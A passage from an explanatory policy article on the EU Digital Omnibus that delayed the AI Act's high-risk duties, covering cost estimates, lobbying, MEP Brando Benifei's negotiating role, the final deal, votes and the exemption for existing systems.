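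Businesses consistently report needing at least 12 months to comply with even a single standard after it appears, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. If so, the six months offered for Annex III were too short, and the software company in the March 2027 example would be half a year late. But these businesses benefit from a long estimate, and they can start work from draft standards.

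Small companies had different priorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), reported that in the Commission's consultation they had asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Their requests were close to the alternative in the S&D letter, but that approach depended on the Commission and the standards bodies producing the help in time.

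Some critics thought the argument about dates missed the Act's real problems. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) proposed collecting data on how the law worked and revising it when, for instance, reported incidents or small companies' costs passed a set level. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objected that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems, which a later start would do little to change.

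### Did the delay reward lateness?

Raposo also argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. The Commission, the national governments and the standards bodies had all fallen behind, and a delay spared them an embarrassing deadline.

Keeping the original date would have put most of the cost of these failures on companies, which is a good reason to allow some extra time. The proposed mechanism was harder to defend, because each month of delay in the help would have postponed the duties by another month until the final dates took over, and the Commission would have decided when the help was good enough. A company that had already paid to prepare for August 2026 would also have gained little, while a competitor that had waited would have put off the expense.

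The final dates limited this effect, but Morrison Foerster criticised them because they would apply even if the standards were still missing. Companies disagreed about the best solution. Telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place, whereas the Computer & Communications Industry Association preferred fixed dates, according to Niestadt. Parliament and the Council later chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and keep some pressure on the drafters.

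### The savings and the missing impact assessment

The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, it put the savings from all the AI amendments at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Subtracting the savings from the delay leaves the same amount at both ends of the range:

297.2 − 68 = 433.2 − 204 = €229.2 million

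The delay therefore accounted for between 23% and 47% of the total and for all the uncertainty in it. Of the remaining €229.2 million, Niestadt attributes €222.75 million to dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

The estimate is imprecise, since its upper figure is three times its lower one. A delay also moves much of the expense into later years, because companies must still meet the requirements once they apply. It saves money in the long run only as far as standards make compliance cheaper or spare companies from doing work twice. The estimate includes savings to business but not what job applicants or patients might lose while they wait for the safeguards.

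A full impact assessment could have compared the two sides, but the Commission did not carry one out. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options worth testing against each other. Its own guidelines require an assessment when it has a choice between options, and it had several, including fixed dates, a longer wait after the standards and a separate law containing only the delay.

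The best defence of the Commission's decision is that the high-risk duties were less than nine months away, and a full assessment could have left too little time to change them. The Commission had also consulted widely, receiving 513 responses to its autumn call for evidence alone, and it published a staff analysis alongside the proposal. Still, Benifei and his colleagues were largely right to complain about the missing factual assessment.

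The Commission also argued that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it did not change which systems the Act covered or what it required of them. But the proposal would change when those requirements applied, so someone rejected for a job by biased software in early 2027 would have had the Act's protection under the old timetable but not under the new one.

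### Who stood to gain?

Opponents often called the delay a gift to American technology companies. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) linked the Commission's move to "Big Tech pushback". *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, argued that the final package could even harm European companies. Campaign groups counted more than €151 million in lobbying by the technology industry in 2025, according to Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025).

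These accounts show that American companies and the US government wanted weaker digital rules, but not that they were the main cause of this delay. Verdict's example of direct American lobbying concerned the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the November proposal did not postpone the duties covering those models. European companies and governments had openly asked for more time on high-risk systems. Philips and Siemens, whose chief executives backed the July letter, make medical equipment, so they had an obvious interest of their own in a delay.

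The delay therefore benefited makers of high-risk systems, both European and foreign, and disadvantaged the people those systems assess. Euronews reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025) that more than 50 organisations, including the European consumer group BEUC, had warned Virkkunen in July that a delay would undermine accountability.

### A delay with its own deadline

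The Commission put the postponement in the same bill as its other changes to the Act. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) warned that if Parliament and the Council failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the original high-risk duties would take effect, perhaps only for a few months before the delay replaced them. She noted that Parliament had needed nine months just to settle its negotiating position on an earlier omnibus, about sustainability rules. A separate bill could have secured the extra time first. Caroli had worked for Benifei on the original law but was giving her own view.

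DIGITALEUROPE disliked the combination for a different reason, fearing that the rush to secure the delay would leave no time for deeper simplification. The S&D letter had predicted that a delay would cause legal uncertainty. In the short term the proposal did cause it, because companies no longer knew whether to prepare for August 2026 or a later date. Only a quick agreement could end this uncertainty, so opposing the delay outright became riskier for any MEP who wanted legal certainty.

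## Benifei's part in negotiating the delay, 2026

Benifei negotiated the delay as the S&D group's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee, a lesser post than the one he had held on the original Act. The co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), for the internal market committee, and McNamara for the civil liberties committee. The S&D's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee was Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian, as Stieffatre reported in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

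The S&D group had limited bargaining power. When the two committees voted on 18 March, the EPP and the three groups to its right made up 60 of the 118 members who took part, enough for a majority without the S&D if all four groups agreed.

### The demands on the table

The S&D letter of November 2025 is still the best evidence of what Benifei wanted. Its signatories opposed any delay, as well as lighter registration duties and wider use of sensitive data to check for bias.

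Members of the two committees later proposed more than 400 amendments. European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*, a digest from a trade association for outdoor brands, attributes several to Axel Voss of the EPP but none to Benifei. The digest therefore shows which options MEPs were considering, but not what he personally demanded.

The co-rapporteurs' draft had already dropped the conditions in the Commission's proposal and turned its two final dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, into fixed start dates. Voss proposed the same dates, in line with the Council's wording from January. The earliest start proposed for Annex III was 1 December 2026, a delay of four months. Two amendments would have delayed both sets of duties until August 2028.

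Another amendment would have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards. For instance, employers could have begun telling workers about high-risk AI systems on time while software makers waited for a standard on accuracy.

Table.Media reported on 5 March that the shadow rapporteurs were seeking a delay. It did not name Benifei, and its headline referred to a majority of lawmakers, so the report is weak evidence that he had accepted a delay by then.

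MEPs were more divided over registration. The Commission wanted companies to document why they consider an Annex III system exempt, but no longer to register it in the EU's public database. Six amendments would have deleted the Commission's justification for the change, and another would have kept registration but simplified the procedure. Five others would have removed even the duty to document.

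The Commission proposed that it and governments should only encourage companies to teach their employees about AI. Some MEPs wanted to keep a general duty on companies to do this, while others preferred guidance and support, especially for small firms.

### Parliament's March position

The co-rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs settled most of these points in private. Their compromise text of 11 March, described in Stieffatre's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*, kept the fixed dates and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also dropped the requirement of "strict" necessity for using sensitive data to find bias in systems that are not high-risk.

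The report that the committees adopted a week later restored the strict test (European Parliament, 2026). It also kept registration, with less information to submit, and required companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. These changes all moved the text towards the S&D's position, though it is unclear who secured them.

The committees approved the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Among S&D members, 21 voted in favour, 3 abstained and none voted against. Benifei does not appear in the roll call, probably because, as a substitute, he could vote only in place of an absent colleague.

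The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists a separate vote on the committee's registration amendment. Political groups usually ask for a separate vote when they want to oppose one part of a text but not the rest, so registration was probably still contested.

### The dispute over regulated products

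In its position, Parliament also made a large concession to industry by proposing to move every product safety law in Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, including machinery, toys and medical devices. For products under Section B, the duties apply only once the EU has written them into the product laws.

Under that plan, the maker of a surgical robot would have had to follow only medical device law until the Commission added rules on AI, and the Commission had no deadline for adding them. Industry argued that these products already go through demanding safety checks, and that a second set of rules would duplicate paperwork and costs. That argument is fair where both laws require the same evidence.

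But the older laws often do not address AI. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Caroli, Benifei's former adviser, gave the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. She said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU updated the toy law. McNamara warned in the same article that the change could delay standards and amount to deregulation rather than simplification, but as co-rapporteur he had to defend Parliament's position.

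The trilogue of 28 April failed over this issue. Shortly before the next round, Agence Europe reported that Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the countries opposing Parliament's plan. Germany wanted to move industrial products to Section B and leave the rest where they were.

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explained how Parliament's left had helped to create this situation. Knowing that it was in the minority, the left focused its influence on the nudifier ban and gave way to the right on the exemption for regulated products, which it expected the Commission and the member states to reject later. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then lobbied for the exemption, the Commission began to soften, and France and Italy moved towards Germany's position.

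Negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. They exempted machinery from the Act but kept the other eleven product sectors under it. The Commission must add suitable AI requirements to the machinery rules before August 2028, when the other sectors have to comply.

Caroli does not say what Benifei himself advised. As one of the S&D's two shadow rapporteurs, he very likely had a say in the strategy, which mostly worked, but only because enough governments held firm. The left may also have made concessions for a nudifier ban it would have won anyway, since the Council already supported one by the time Parliament's negotiators wrote theirs. The left did have a reason to press for an early start, because the Council had proposed applying the ban from about February 2027.

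### What the final law changed

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Annex III duties (such as CV-sorting software) | Conditional, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of Annex I duties (such as AI in surgical robots) | Conditional, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
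| Registration of listed systems that companies consider not high-risk | Abolish | Keep, with less information | Keep, with less information |
| Machinery | Keep under the Act | Exempt, along with the other product sectors | Exempt machinery only |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 November 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Nudifier apps | No ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026, extended to child sexual abuse material |
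| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it | Companies have a weaker duty than before |

The signatories of the S&D letter lost on the main question. The fixed dates were the latest the Commission's plan allowed, so the duties could no longer start sooner if the standards were ready early. In return, companies knew when they had to comply.

The signatories did better on registration. A company whose tool only converts CVs into one format must still register it, so outsiders can see and question its claim to an exemption. The signatories lost the argument over which AI systems the rule on sensitive data should cover. Companies may now use such data to correct bias in any AI system, but only where strictly necessary.

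Keeping even a weaker training duty also reduces the savings the Commission had promised, because abolishing the duty accounted for more than half of its upper estimate of €433.2 million.

The law also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. This gives makers of regulated products some of the relief they had sought through the wider exemption.

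### The final votes

The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, and Parliament's two committees followed on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), about a month before the original deadline.

HowTheyVote.eu, a site that compiles Parliament's roll calls, counted 114 S&D members in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining in the June vote. Those totals do not show how Benifei voted. His group's support was not decisive by then. Parliament ignores abstentions when it counts a majority at this stage, so the law would have passed by 309 votes to 171 even if those 114 members had opposed it.

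Support had fallen by 146 votes since March. Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from three groups on the right: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), the Patriots for Europe and the Europe of Sovereign Nations group.

### Too much relief or too little?

The ECR abstained because it thought the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, as its shadow rapporteur Piotr Müller explained in the June debate. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots tried to have the deal rejected but lost by 468 votes to 135. The ECR had backed the committee text in March, though it was already complaining that the text fell short on competitiveness. Between the two votes, the exemption for regulated products had shrunk from twelve sectors to one, which may explain why the ECR moved from support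 to abstention.

The digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and other organisations called on Parliament to reject the deal for the opposite reason. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argued that lawmakers should never have reopened the Act before its main parts applied. EDRi welcomed the survival of the registration duty but criticised politicians for "presenting limited damage control as victories".

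Rejecting the agreement made sense for anyone who considered the original deadline workable, because the high-risk duties would then have begun in August 2026. But the EU would also have lost the nudifier ban, and companies and regulators would have had to apply the rules without standards. The Greens said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", yet 35 of the 46 Greens who took part in the vote were in favour.

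Caroli called the process a "qualified success" because negotiators met the deadline, kept the changes fairly narrow and left the core requirements intact. She used to work for Benifei, which gives her inside knowledge but also a stake in the original law. Her judgment is convincing on what the Act requires of new systems, but less so for systems that reach the market before the new dates.

### Systems already on the market

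Under Article 111, a system already on sale when the Act's high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its maker later changes it significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

The postponement widens this gap. CV-sorting software first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable, but may never have to under the new one. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, told Soares that this gives companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected a large share of high-risk systems to escape the rules permanently.

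Part of this objection has a good answer. The exemption was in the original Act, and it spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully. Commercial software also changes often, so many systems will eventually need an update large enough to bring them under the rules. Public authorities, which use AI in areas such as welfare and policing, do not get a permanent exemption.

The reply is weaker for Annex III systems released during the extra 16 months. A company can avoid or postpone major changes, and a rejected job applicant cannot force one. Parliament and the Council could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems while giving makers of later ones until December 2027 to comply. On 26 March, MEPs voted on three amendments to the relevant paragraph, but a week later Soares found that both institutions' positions still left the gap open.

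### Benifei on liability since the deal

In his October 2026 interview with Jahangir, Benifei discussed how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. If recruitment software treats applicants unfairly, the fault could lie with the maker of the underlying model, the software company or the employer. An applicant would struggle to prove which, because the companies hold the evidence. The liability directive that the Commission withdrew would have made such claims easier to prove.

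Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that Benifei was one of several MEPs who saw gaps in the law after the summer's incidents with AI agents. The others included Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, so the concern crosses party lines. Uuk said that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies ran experiments that could harm them.

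Virkkunen took a different view at a summit in Dublin that week, repeatedly saying that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. The Act may give regulators enough power, since they can investigate and fine companies, but a fine does not compensate a business hacked by an AI agent. Any new EU liability law would have to start with a proposal from the Commission.
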